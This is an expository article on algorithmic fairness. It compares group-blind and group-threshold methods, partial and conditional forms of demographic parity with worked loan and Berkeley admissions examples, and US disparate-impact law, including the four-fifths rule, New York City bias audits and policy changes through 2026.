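Their first test used invented hiring data for 2,000 people. Past employers had hired on work experience alone, and men averaged 11 years of experience while women averaged 5. Women also had longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. The method nearly equalised men's and women's hiring rates by favouring long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience, whom employers would previously have hired, and accepted some long-haired men who would previously have had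 too little experience.

Few employers would record hair length, so the second test used real applications to a master's programme at a large American university. About 9,000 people applied over 11 years, and the admission rates for men and women were within one percentage point of each other. Lipton and colleagues simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections in the data. The other features only weakly indicated gender. A model using them would rank a random woman as more likely to be female than a random man 59% of the time.

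An ordinary model trained on these data admitted women at 71.4% of the men's rate. The group-blind method raised this to 77.6%, the highest it could reach. It also rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model would have admitted, including five women whose other features resembled men's. Separate thresholds for men and women reached 78.3% with the same accuracy, and almost 100% when accuracy fell by less than one further percentage point.

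The method harmed only five women, but it was supposed to help women. With group thresholds, the decision-maker can avoid this kind of harm completely by requiring that nobody in the disadvantaged group lose a place they would otherwise have had.

Lipton and colleagues then compared the methods on five public datasets. The table shows the protected group's rate of positive predictions as a percentage of the other group's rate, so 100% is parity. The last column gives this percentage for group thresholds at the same accuracy as the group-blind method.

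| Prediction and sensitive attribute | Ordinary model | Group-blind method | Group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by gender | 31% | 29% | 53% |
| Response to bank marketing, by marital status | 82% | 102% | 100% |
| Credit card default, by gender | 88% | 85% | 100% |
| Employees leaving, by marital status | 65% | 69% | 100% |
| Customers leaving, by marital status | 49% | 84% | 100% |

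Group thresholds came closer to parity than the group-blind method on every dataset. On the credit card data, the group-blind method made the disparity slightly worse and reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%. Leaving the ordinary model unchanged would have been better on both counts, so blindness alone cannot explain the result. Some of the poor performance comes from the method only approximating the parity constraint. However, the theorem shows that even a perfect group-blind method could not beat group thresholds.

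Group-blind training also changes the lender's estimate of each person's chance of repaying, and Lipton and colleagues point out that it is then unclear what the scores mean. With group thresholds, the lender can keep an ordinary estimate, and people can argue openly about how far apart the thresholds should be.

These methods also create bad incentives. A designer can improve the trade-off between accuracy and parity by collecting features that reveal people's group, even if those features have nothing to do with the outcome. Applicants also have a reason to change such features. For example, a hiring rule that rewards long hair gives women a reason to conform to a stereotype. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) argues that, given such incentives, group-blind methods risk amplifying the injustices they are meant to address.

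### When a stricter lender accepts people it used to reject

When a lender applies one score to everyone, raising the threshold never causes a rejected person to be accepted. Decisions with this property are called nested. Under demographic parity, the best rules that use the sensitive attribute are always nested, because as the break-even score rises, the share q accepted from each group falls, so every group's threshold rises.

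The best unaware rules may not be nested, as an example adapted from Divol and Gaucher shows. A lender has 600 applicants, 300 from each of two groups, and knows only which of four districts each applicant lives in.

| District | Applicants | In group one | In group two | Chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 100 | 90 | 10 | 65% |
| Park | 200 | 140 | 60 | 58% |
| Harbour | 100 | 10 | 90 | 65% |
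| Mill | 200 | 60 | 140 | 20% |

Accepting everyone in Hill gives group one 80 more loans than group two, and so does accepting everyone in Park. Accepting everyone in Harbour or everyone in Mill gives group two 80 more. Parity therefore requires the lender to balance Hill and Park against Harbour and Mill. Loans in Mill lose so much money that in practice the lender can use only Harbour, which can balance either Hill or Park, but not both.

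Suppose the lender breaks even at a 60% chance of repayment. Loans in Park would lose money, so it accepts Hill and Harbour and earns 200 × 5 = 1,000. If its costs then fall so that it breaks even at 45%, each loan in Hill earns 20 and each loan in Park earns 13. But Park has twice as many applicants, so loans there earn 2,600 in total, compared with 2,000 in Hill. The lender therefore accepts Park and Harbour. Its lower threshold leads it to reject applicants in Hill, who are among the most likely to repay.

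No single score can produce both decisions, because Hill would need a score of at least 60 for the lender to accept it at the higher threshold and below 45 for the lender to reject it at the lower one.

The unaware score with the smallest squared error under parity gives 60.3 to Park and Harbour, and 35 to Hill and Mill. With a threshold of 45, this score leads to the best decisions. With a threshold of 60, the lender accepts Park and Harbour and earns 100, but could have earned 1,000 by accepting Hill and Harbour. Both choices satisfy parity, so an audit of selection rates would not reveal the mistake.

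Divol and Gaucher prove that regression and classification agree exactly when the best unaware fair decisions are nested. In that case, applying any threshold to the best unaware fair score gives the best fair decisions at that threshold. Otherwise, the score gives worse decisions than necessary for at least one threshold.

The reason is that squared error adds up the losses from decisions at every threshold. If someone's expected outcome is m, their score is r, and L is a number below all the scores, then

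(r − m)² = (L − m)² + 2 ∫ (t − m) dt,

where the integral runs from L to r. The integral covers the thresholds at which this person would be accepted, and t − m is the expected loss from accepting them when t is the break-even point. Averaged over everyone, the squared error is therefore a fixed amount plus twice the total loss from the decisions at all thresholds. Agarwal and colleagues based their grid method on a version of this relationship.

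Solving the classification problem separately at each threshold gives the smallest possible total loss. If the resulting decisions are nested, they can be combined into one score by giving each person the highest threshold at which the lender would still accept them. This score achieves that minimum, so it is also the best fair regression predictor. If the decisions are not nested, no score can reproduce them all, and the best score trades off losses at different thresholds.

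In the example with a northern and a southern district, the decisions are nested. The best unaware fair score subtracts 10 points in the north and adds 10 in the south. A threshold of 60 on this score therefore gives the thresholds found above, 70 in the north and 50 in the south.

Divol and Gaucher's counterexample is artificial, like the one with four districts, and they do not estimate how often real data violate nestedness. Their theorems cover only two groups and assume that the designer knows the true distribution of features, outcomes and groups. A lender that cannot use the attribute and expects its threshold to change therefore has reason to check the decisions at each threshold it may use. The best fair score will keep acceptance rates equal between groups at every threshold, but some of the decisions may be worse than parity requires.

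## Partial forms of demographic parity

Someone who wants some of the benefits of demographic parity with fewer of its drawbacks can weaken it in three ways. They can let the groups' score distributions differ by a limited amount, require them to match only at certain scores, or compare only people who share a legitimate factor, such as income or the department they applied to.

### Limiting the distance between groups

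Wang and colleagues limit the Wasserstein distance between any two groups' score distributions to ε, and look for the most accurate predictor that meets this limit. Setting ε to zero requires exact parity. For two groups and squared error, they derive exact formulas.

Let Δ*(u) = Q_A(u) − Q_B(u) be the original gap between the groups at rank u, and let Q̄(u) be the weighted average of their scores at that rank, which is the fair score under exact parity. If the new scores have weighted average M(u) and gap Δ(u), the squared error they add is

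∫ (M(u) − Q̄(u))² du + w_A w_B ∫ (Δ(u) − Δ*(u))² du.

The limit applies only to the gap, so changing the average would add error without helping to meet the limit. The best predictor therefore keeps M = Q̄ and uses the permitted gap closest to the original. At rank u, members of group A score Q̄(u) + w_B Δ(u) and members of group B score Q̄(u) − w_A Δ(u).

The best gap depends on which distance the designer limits:

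- A limit on W2 multiplies every gap by the same factor, ε / W2.
- A limit on W1 subtracts the same number of points from every gap, and gaps smaller than that number become zero. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding.
- A limit on the largest gap at any rank, written W∞, cuts every larger gap to ε and leaves the others alone. This is clipping.

In the loan example, the original gap is 10 + 4z points and W2 is 10.8. The table shows the effect of limiting each distance to 5 points.

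| | Original scores | W1 at most 5 | W2 at most 5 | Largest gap at most 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap at the 10th percentile | 4.9 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| Gap at the median | 10.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 5.0 |
| Gap at the 90th percentile | 15.1 | 9.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Selection-rate gap at 60 (percentage points) | 39.4 | 23.4 | 18.8 | 17.1 |
| Added squared error | 0 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 8.5 |

Exact parity adds 24.4 to the squared error. The W2 limit keeps 46% of every gap and adds 29% as much error. In general, removing a share s of the W2 distance adds s² times as much error as exact parity does, so removing the first half of the distance adds a quarter of that error and removing the last tenth adds 19%. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, where limiting the distance to half its original value removed almost half the gap on new data and added about a quarter as much error as exact parity.

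However, a limit in points can still allow very different acceptance rates. With W2 at 5 and a threshold of 60, the lender would still accept 44.4% of group A and 25.5% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.57, well below the four-fifths that American hiring guidelines use.

The W1 limit is the loosest of the three and leaves the largest gaps at the top, where the lender makes its loans. The limit on the largest gap has a clearer meaning for decisions, because if the lender lowered group B's threshold by 5 points, that group's acceptance rate would be at least as high as group A's.

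With more than two groups, the designer usually has to find the best scores numerically. In a simulation with groups of 20%, 30% and 50%, Wang and colleagues halved the largest distance. As under exact parity, the smallest group's scores moved furthest, almost three times as far as the largest group's.

The limit is also absolute. Wang and colleagues contrast it with earlier work by Chzhen and Schreuder, who measure improvement relative to the disparity of the unconstrained predictor. A relative target such as "halve the disparity" still allows a large disparity if the original was very large.

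### Predicted incomes in California

Wang and colleagues tried their method on 2018 census survey records of 207,019 Californian adults with an income. They used 40% of the records to train a model of the logarithm of income, 30% to set the adjustment and 30% to test the result. The model's nine features included occupation, education and sex, but not race. The adjustment made afterwards did depend on race.

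With white and non-white adults as the two groups, the original model explained 58.2% of the variance in the outcome. The groups' predictions were 0.19 apart by either W1 or W2, which corresponds to incomes about 20% apart. Setting the limit to zero reduced the gap in the test data by more than 90% and lowered the share of variance explained by 0.78 percentage points. Setting it to about half the original gap roughly halved the gap in the test data and restored roughly 61% of the lost accuracy.

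The formula for squared error predicts about 73%. Much of the shortfall seems to come from estimating people's ranks, which reduces accuracy somewhat even when the limit hardly changes the scores. The variance explained rose from 58.09% to 58.17% at the last step, when the limit stopped binding and the method returned the original predictions. Excluding that jump, the model regained about 69%.

The limit held less well with three groups. Wang and colleagues compared white, Black and Asian adults, and adjusted the predictions until the fitted distributions matched almost perfectly. In the test data, however, the largest gap fell only from 0.279 to 0.082. The variance explained fell by about one percentage point. In a simulated classification task, the largest gap in log-odds was limited to 1.11 but reached 1.26 on new data. A designer who must stay below a limit should therefore aim for a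 tighter one and check the resulting gap on people whose data were not used to set the adjustment.

About three quarters of the people used to set the three-group adjustment were white, but at every limit the largest gap in the test data was between Black and Asian adults. An audit that compared each group only with white adults would have missed it.

These results come from a single split of the data. Wang and colleagues also entered occupations as arbitrary code numbers, which may have made the original model worse. The small loss of accuracy is therefore not a good guide to other prediction tasks. The loss was much larger on the crime data in earlier experiments.

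### Parity at chosen thresholds

Many rules and audits look at only a few points of a distribution. British and European pay-reporting rules ask for medians and quartiles, and lending audits often compare approval rates at the cut-offs that lenders actually use. Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, argue that parity at such points can be a better target than parity everywhere. Their main constraint is

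P(R ≤ z_m | A = a) = ℓ_m  for every group a and each chosen pair (z_m, ℓ_m).

The designer chooses both the threshold z_m and the share ℓ_m of each group that should score at or below it. With a share of 0.5, for example, every group's median must equal the threshold. A looser version requires the groups' shares to be equal but does not fix their value in advance, and another requires the shares to be equal at every threshold within a range of scores.

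The best predictor sets a penalty, which may be negative and differs between groups, for scoring at or below each threshold. It then assigns each person the score that minimizes the squared change from their original score plus the penalties. Most people keep their original score, because changing it can lower this total only if the new score crosses a threshold.

Suppose the lender in the loan example wants 38.2% of each group to score at least 60. Members of group A who score between 60 and 63.6 drop to just under 60, and members of group B who score between 52.4 and 60 rise to 60. Everyone else keeps their score. This adds 2.2 to the squared error, 9% of what exact parity adds.

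The problem appears when the threshold changes. If the lender raises it from 60 to 61, it accepts 38.2% of group A but only 8.5% of group B. More than a quarter of group B now has a score of exactly 60, although these people's chances of repaying range from 52% to 60%. The lender can no longer tell from the score which of them are more likely to repay.

Charpentier and colleagues tested the approach on simulated data and on the data about crime in American communities. Adding thresholds brought the groups' distributions closer together but moved the predictions further from the original ones. Both effects were greatest when parity was required at every point of the grid. They measured the loss from these constraints as the distance from the unconstrained model's predictions, so their results do not directly show how much worse the predictions fit actual outcomes.

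The choice of thresholds also determines which group's scores have to change. One experiment used thresholds at the quartiles of all scores, and then at the quartiles of one group. With the second choice, only the other group's scores have to change, which can hurt performance if the two groups start far apart.

Charpentier and colleagues warn that badly chosen points can hide disparities elsewhere in the distribution, and that an organisation could use them to make a show of compliance. They recommend publishing the chosen points and testing how the results change with other choices. This is sensible because an employer that knows an audit will check only medians has little reason to address disparities among its highest salaries.

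### Parity above a threshold

Le Nhat, Denis and Hebiri (2026), in *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression*, require equal selection rates at a chosen threshold α and at every higher one. One of their examples is a hospital that intensively monitors patients with a high predicted risk. Differences among low-risk patients matter less in this case because none of them would be monitored.

In one version, the designer also fixes the share p of each group that should score at or below α. The best predictor then gives people in the top 1 − p of each group the same score as under exact parity. Everyone else keeps their original score, capped at α.

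Suppose the lender again wants 38.2% of each group above 60. The top 38.2% of each group now have the same score distribution, so the lender can raise the threshold to 61 or 75 and still accept equal shares of both groups. But if it lowers the threshold to 55, it accepts 66.2% of group A and 38.2% of group B.

This protection covers fewer than four in ten people but adds about 16.4 to the squared error, two thirds of what exact parity adds, because the gaps between the groups are largest at the top of the distribution. Limiting parity to the top therefore avoids little of the error that exact parity adds here. It would avoid much more if the groups differed mainly at the bottom.

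Le Nhat and colleagues also let the method choose p to minimise the error in the scores. In the loan example, it would put only 28.8% of each group above 60, because moving more members of group A down to 60 adds less error than moving more members of group B above it. The lender would then make 288 loans instead of 382. This choice of p doesn't depend on how many loans the lender wants to make, so a designer with a fixed number of places should set p directly.

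Scores can also pile up just above the threshold. The fair score at the median is only 57, so if the lender wanted half of each group above 60, the method would lift everyone between the 50th and 61st percentiles to barely above 60. No best predictor exists here because there is no smallest number above 60, so Le Nhat and colleagues add a margin of 0.00001. In one of their simulations, one group's scores piled up just above the threshold, while the other group had no scores just below it. A very small increase in the threshold would then reverse many decisions.

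They tested the method on simulated data and on three real datasets: law students' grades, crime in American communities, and Californian house prices with north and south as the groups. In every case, the method made the groups' distributions above the threshold nearly equal. Lowering the threshold applied parity to more of the scores, which raised the error and reduced the overall disparity until the results matched those of exact parity.

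### Comparing people with the same legitimate factor

Conditional demographic parity requires equal distributions only among people who share some factor L that the decision-maker may legitimately take into account:

P(R ≤ r | L = l, A = a) = P(R ≤ r | L = l)  for every score r, group a and value l.

The best-known illustration is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. For autumn 1973, the university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. But applicants applied to individual departments, and each department made its own decisions. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest:

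| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Applicants, men | Applicants, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments and only a slightly lower rate in the other two. Their overall rate was lower because most of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. More than half of the men applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7% of the women. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses when the data is split into groups.

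The overall gap between groups a and b splits into two parts. If s_a(l) is the share of group a with factor l, and q_a(l) is the selection rate of those people, then

overall gap = Σ s_b(l) × (q_a(l) − q_b(l)) + Σ (s_a(l) − s_b(l)) × q_a(l),

where both sums run over all values of l. The first sum compares people with the same factor, and the second reflects how the factor itself differs between the groups. With men as group a and women as group b, the first sum is almost exactly zero in these six departments, so the second accounts for the whole gap of about 14 percentage points. Conditional parity forces the first sum to be zero and places no restriction on the second.

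The two parts can also cancel out. *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (Ghassemi, Mishler and colleagues, 2024) gives an invented example in which a lender approves 80% of men with high incomes, 60% with medium incomes and 40% with low incomes. The rates for women are 20 percentage points lower at every level. But 60% of the women have high incomes and 10% have low incomes, while 10% of the men have high incomes and 60% have low incomes, so the lender approves 50% of each sex overall and satisfies demographic parity.

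### Combining many comparisons into one number

An auditor who wants a single measure of conditional disparity must choose a weight for each value of the factor. Freedman and colleagues weight the Berkeley departments by their total number of applicants, which gives admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. They conclude that any bias was against men. If we instead weight the departments by the number of women who applied, both rates are about 30%.

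Nearly all of the women's four-point advantage comes from department A, which received a fifth of all applications but only 108 from women. There is therefore good reason to doubt that departments generally favoured men, but much weaker evidence that they generally favoured women.

Ghassemi and colleagues consider weighting each value of the factor equally, by its share of the population, or by the average of its shares in the two groups, which keeps the larger group from dominating. At each value, they measure the distance between the groups' entire score distributions.

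Conditional parity is also hard to achieve. A model that uses only the legitimate factors satisfies it automatically but may predict poorly. A designer can instead impose ordinary parity separately at each value of the factor, which works for six departments but not for hundreds of income levels with a few people each. Ghassemi and colleagues add a penalty for conditional disparity during training, which lets the model learn from everyone at once and does not require the sensitive attribute at prediction time. Their method still needs several people at each value, so a designer has to divide a continuous factor such as income into bands, and differences within a band can go unnoticed.

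### When the legitimate factor carries discrimination

The usual conclusion that Berkeley's admissions were not biased by sex assumes that the choice of department is a fair reason for different admission rates. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* puts this in causal terms. Sex could affect admission directly, through the committees' decisions, or indirectly, through the department an applicant chose. Observers cleared the university because they did not consider the indirect path unfair.

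Someone could accept all the figures and still disagree. Suppose schools had discouraged girls from subjects whose graduate departments had plenty of places. The admissions committees would have done nothing wrong, but comparing men and women within departments would hide the effect of that discouragement. The university might share some responsibility if it decided how many places each department had. Checking conditional parity can therefore help identify who caused a disparity, but it cannot show that the disparity is acceptable.

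*Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that the justification for the chosen factors has to come from outside the mathematics, usually from law or knowledge of the field, and that these factors can encode historical unfairness. In the earlier example of two districts, the lender's single threshold satisfied parity within each district while accepting 65% of one group and 35% of the other. If past housing discrimination had kept the second group out of the north, treating district as a legitimate factor would excuse the effects of that discrimination.

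The choice of permitted factors can also make conditional parity trivial to satisfy. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025), which applies a version for average premiums, points out that conditional parity with no permitted factors is ordinary demographic parity, while permitting every feature reduces it to ignoring the sensitive attribute. Any predictor that ignores the attribute then passes, because it gives the same score to everyone with the same features. If a lender named its own credit score as the permitted factor, every rule that depended only on the score would satisfy conditional parity, however biased the score was.

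*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* permits a factor only if it reflects real differences in expected losses consistently across groups and does not act as a proxy for the protected attribute. These conditions can conflict. For example, income may predict repayment equally well in every group and still reveal a lot about which group someone belongs to.

*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) proposes fixing the list of legitimate rating factors before testing whether groups with the same factors face the same distribution of prices. This stops a company from adding factors until the disparity disappears, although a company or regulator still has to defend each factor. The paper also describes a version of the test that tolerates a limited ratio between groups.

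## Selection-rate rules in discrimination law and hiring audits

American employment law compares selection rates but does not require them to be equal. A large gap between groups starts an inquiry, but an employer with a good enough reason for the gap does not have to close it.

### Disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating people differently because of one of these characteristics. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes one group more than another without adequate justification.

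The Supreme Court established liability for disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

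The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), traces the history from *Griggs* to 1991, when Congress wrote the procedure into the statute. A claim now has three steps:

1. The person suing shows that a particular practice, such as a test, causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer can answer by showing that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
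3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The first step ignores outcomes, as demographic parity does. Outcomes matter in the second step, because employers usually defend a test by showing that people with higher scores do the job better. Title VII also states that it does not require preferential treatment for a group because of an imbalance in the workforce.

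Using outcomes again means relying on records that may be distorted. If managers' ratings are prejudiced, a test that predicts those ratings will look job-related.

### The four-fifths guideline

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other federal bodies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If an employer hires 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold.

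The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. If an employer hires three of ten men and two of ten women, the ratio is 0.67, but hiring one more woman would make the rates equal, so the figures are weak evidence of adverse impact. With 10,000 applicants of each sex and rates of 50% and 45%, the ratio is 0.9, but chance would almost never produce such a gap. Agencies can treat a gap like this as adverse impact if it also matters in practice. They can take recruitment into account, since a campaign that attracts many more women may lower the share of female applicants who are hired. The EEOC has applied the guideline to AI hiring tools. According to the legal website JD Supra, it described four-fifths as a "rule of thumb".

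Agencies normally look at the whole selection process first. Suppose a test passes 50% of one group and 30% of another, and interviewers then accept 30% of those who passed from the first group and 50% from the second. The employer hires 15% of each group, so under the guidelines the agencies would not usually investigate the test.

The loan example's scores could equally be job applicants' test scores. The ratio then depends heavily on the threshold:

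| Threshold | Group A selected | Group B selected | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 79.8% | 50.0% | 29.8 | 0.63 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 10.6% | 39.4 | 0.21 |
| 70 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 19.6 | 0.03 |

To reach four-fifths with a single threshold, the employer would have to lower it to about 45.6 and accept 83% of all applicants.

None of these ratios determines whether the employer has broken the law. The score is calibrated in both groups, so higher scores go with better outcomes in each, which is the kind of evidence an employer needs at the second step. However, the correlation between score and outcome is only about 0.24, so someone challenging the test could reasonably ask whether another test would predict as well with less impact.

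### New York City's audits of scoring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since 2023, requires independent bias audits of automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. Auditors report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group selection rate. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio.

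When a tool produces a score instead of a yes or no, as many do, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample, as if the employer selected half the candidates. In the loan example the median is about 56.3. About 62.2% of group A and 21.6% of group B score above it, so the reported ratio is 0.35. An employer who used a threshold of 70 would have an actual ratio of 0.03.

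The city's first draft was worse because it compared average scores. In the same population, that would have given a ratio of 50/60, or 0.83, just above four-fifths. The ratio of averages also depends on where the scale starts. Adding 100 to every score would raise the ratio to 0.94 without changing anyone's rank.

Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that neither version can detect differences across the whole range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, so they had a commercial interest in the rules, but their criticism is easy to check. In one of their examples, the lower halves of two groups have the same scores, centred on 30, while the upper halves are centred on 70 and 80. If each half has a standard deviation of 10 and the groups are equal in size, the ratio is about 0.97 at the median but about 0.32 at a threshold of 80.

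Filippi and colleagues propose two measures that cover every possible selection share, from accepting everyone to accepting nobody:

- The first averages the impact ratio over all selection shares. For group B in the loan example, it is about 0.40.
- The second is the proportion of selection shares at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For group B it is about 0.17, because the ratio reaches four-fifths only when the employer accepts at least 83% of applicants.

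The second measure can show disadvantages for both groups at once. In the earlier example of two groups with means of 50 and different spreads, the city's median measure is 1, but if the groups are equal in size, the narrow group reaches four-fifths at about 59% of selection shares and the wide group at about 76%.

As calculated here, both measures give equal weight to every selection share, including ones no employer would use. Filippi and colleagues allow for other weights, and they accept that calculating the ratio at the employer's threshold is better when that threshold is known. An audit of a tool that selects one applicant in twenty should therefore report the ratio at one in twenty. An auditor who doesn't know the threshold could report the ratio at several possible thresholds.

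### What the median measure missed in recruitment data

Filippi and colleagues also examined real scores from a recruitment company. It had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and selected those above 50. The data covered 77,460 candidates with known gender and ethnicity, which gave 20 combinations of model and attribute to check. In four of them, the ratio at the median and the ratio at the company's threshold fell on opposite sides of 0.8 for some group:

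| Model and group | Ratio of averages | Ratio at the median | Ratio at the company's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.86 | 0.800 | 0.786 |
| Model 2, Asian candidates | 0.93 | 0.799 | 0.912 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.89 | 0.852 | 0.746 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.90 | 0.879 | 0.775 |

The median measure missed a ratio below 0.8 in three of the four cases. The difference for model 1 is trivial, so only models 3 and 5 show a substantial disparity that the city's measure would have missed. The median measure also flagged model 2, although the company's actual decisions did not justify it. The ratio of averages stayed above 0.8 in all four cases.

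These results come from one company, and Filippi and colleagues report no margins of error. But a threshold in the middle of the scale should have been an easy case for a measure based on the median, and the researchers had not expected much difference. The discrepancies could be larger for employers who select only the highest scorers.

Few of the required audits seem to reach the public. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only to tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do.

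### Converting test scores within groups

The US government once used an adjustment very close to the one that produces demographic parity. From 1981, state offices working with the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, used it with the General Aptitude Test Battery. Black and Hispanic applicants had lower average scores on this test than white applicants. The offices converted each score into a percentile within the applicant's own group (Black, Hispanic or all others) and used the percentiles to decide whom to refer. In the loan example, a score of 58 would be at the 43rd percentile for a member of group A and the 84th for a member of group B.

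The most accurate fair score also starts from each person's rank within their group and keeps that order, so an employer choosing from the top would select the same people with either score. However, parity in any one office was only approximate because the Employment Service ranked people against national reference groups instead of that office's applicants.

The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the conversion was illegal discrimination. In 1989 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, supported continuing to adjust scores. The test predicted job performance only modestly, so using raw scores would have excluded a larger share of capable Black and Hispanic workers than of capable white workers. The single threshold in the loan example has the same effect on people who would repay. The committee's argument was closer to equal opportunity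 than to demographic parity.

Congress ended the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For these tests, the Act rules out the separate group thresholds that achieve parity with the least loss of accuracy. It is less clear which machine-learning scores count as tests.

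The same Act wrote disparate-impact claims into the statute, so it lets people sue over unequal selection rates while banning the most direct way to equalise them. An employer that wants a smaller gap has to change the test, or how it uses the test, for everyone.

### Equal rates and equal treatment

Changing the procedure for everyone can also be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had given firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better than others. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost such a claim. But the Court said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

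The Office of Legal Counsel takes a stricter view, arguing that nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some group, so broad liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It also considers even a neutral-looking change to be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. This reasoning could also apply to the group-blind methods described earlier, because their designers train them to equalise selection rates.

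The third step of a disparate-impact claim poses a difficulty for this position. A court must decide whether the employer refused an equally effective practice with less impact, and it cannot do so without comparing the effects on each group. The Office of Legal Counsel deals with this by treating disparate impact as a way to uncover hidden intent. If an employer turns down an alternative that would serve it equally well, it may have wanted the disparity. But *Griggs* upheld liability after the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent, so this reading considerably narrows the original idea. The Office replies that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of intentional discrimination anyway.

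The two readings place very different burdens on an employer with a ratio of 0.21. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer would normally need a study showing that its test is valid. For a study that correlates scores with job performance, the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements. Under the Office's own reading, the test is presumed to be job-related, and the employer needs to show only that using it is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose. A challenger would have to prove that the test caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well, taking cost into account.

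A better test can sometimes narrow the gap in selection rates while improving prediction, as when an employer drops an irrelevant requirement like Duke Power's. This eases the conflict between equal rates and equal treatment but cannot always remove it, since even a perfect predictor violates parity when base rates differ.

### The law in December 2026

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC has since stopped investigating disparate-impact claims, according to *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a guide by the law firm Epstein Becker Green. Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that can contain "inherent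 biases".

The Office of Legal Counsel issued its opinion on June 9, 2026, at the EEOC's request, and concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. The Justice Department says the opinion helps implement the executive order. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed the guidelines from federal hiring rules. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* dates the change to July 31. OPM still requires federal employers to use job-related procedures.

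The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines too. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) says the agency plans to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal disparate-impact law. The procedure is in Title VII itself, which only Congress can change, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still use it. The guidelines were never binding in the way a statute is, because Title VII lets the EEOC make binding rules only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting. Crowell & Moring point out that the June opinion does not have the force of law either, although they expect employers to use its arguments in court.

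Employers would also lose an accepted method, described in the guidelines, for showing that a test is job-related. National Law Review warns that they may still need their validation records in court. SIOP (2025), the professional society of industrial and organisational psychologists, argues that without a common framework each manager could define merit as they liked. It adds that validated selection procedures can raise productivity by 20% to 50%. That figure supports using good tests, which employers could still do without the guidelines. Many of the society's members also make a living from work on selection procedures.

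Changes to record-keeping could matter more for measuring selection rates. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the makeup of their workforces by race and sex. Selection rates can't be calculated from those reports, because they cover employees and not applicants. But the EEOC also plans to end the separate requirement to keep records for analysing selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity, and the four-fifths ratio can't be calculated without those records.

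Federal lending policy has moved in the same direction. The executive order directed agencies including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact. In November 2025 the Bureau began the process of removing the theory from its rules on credit discrimination.

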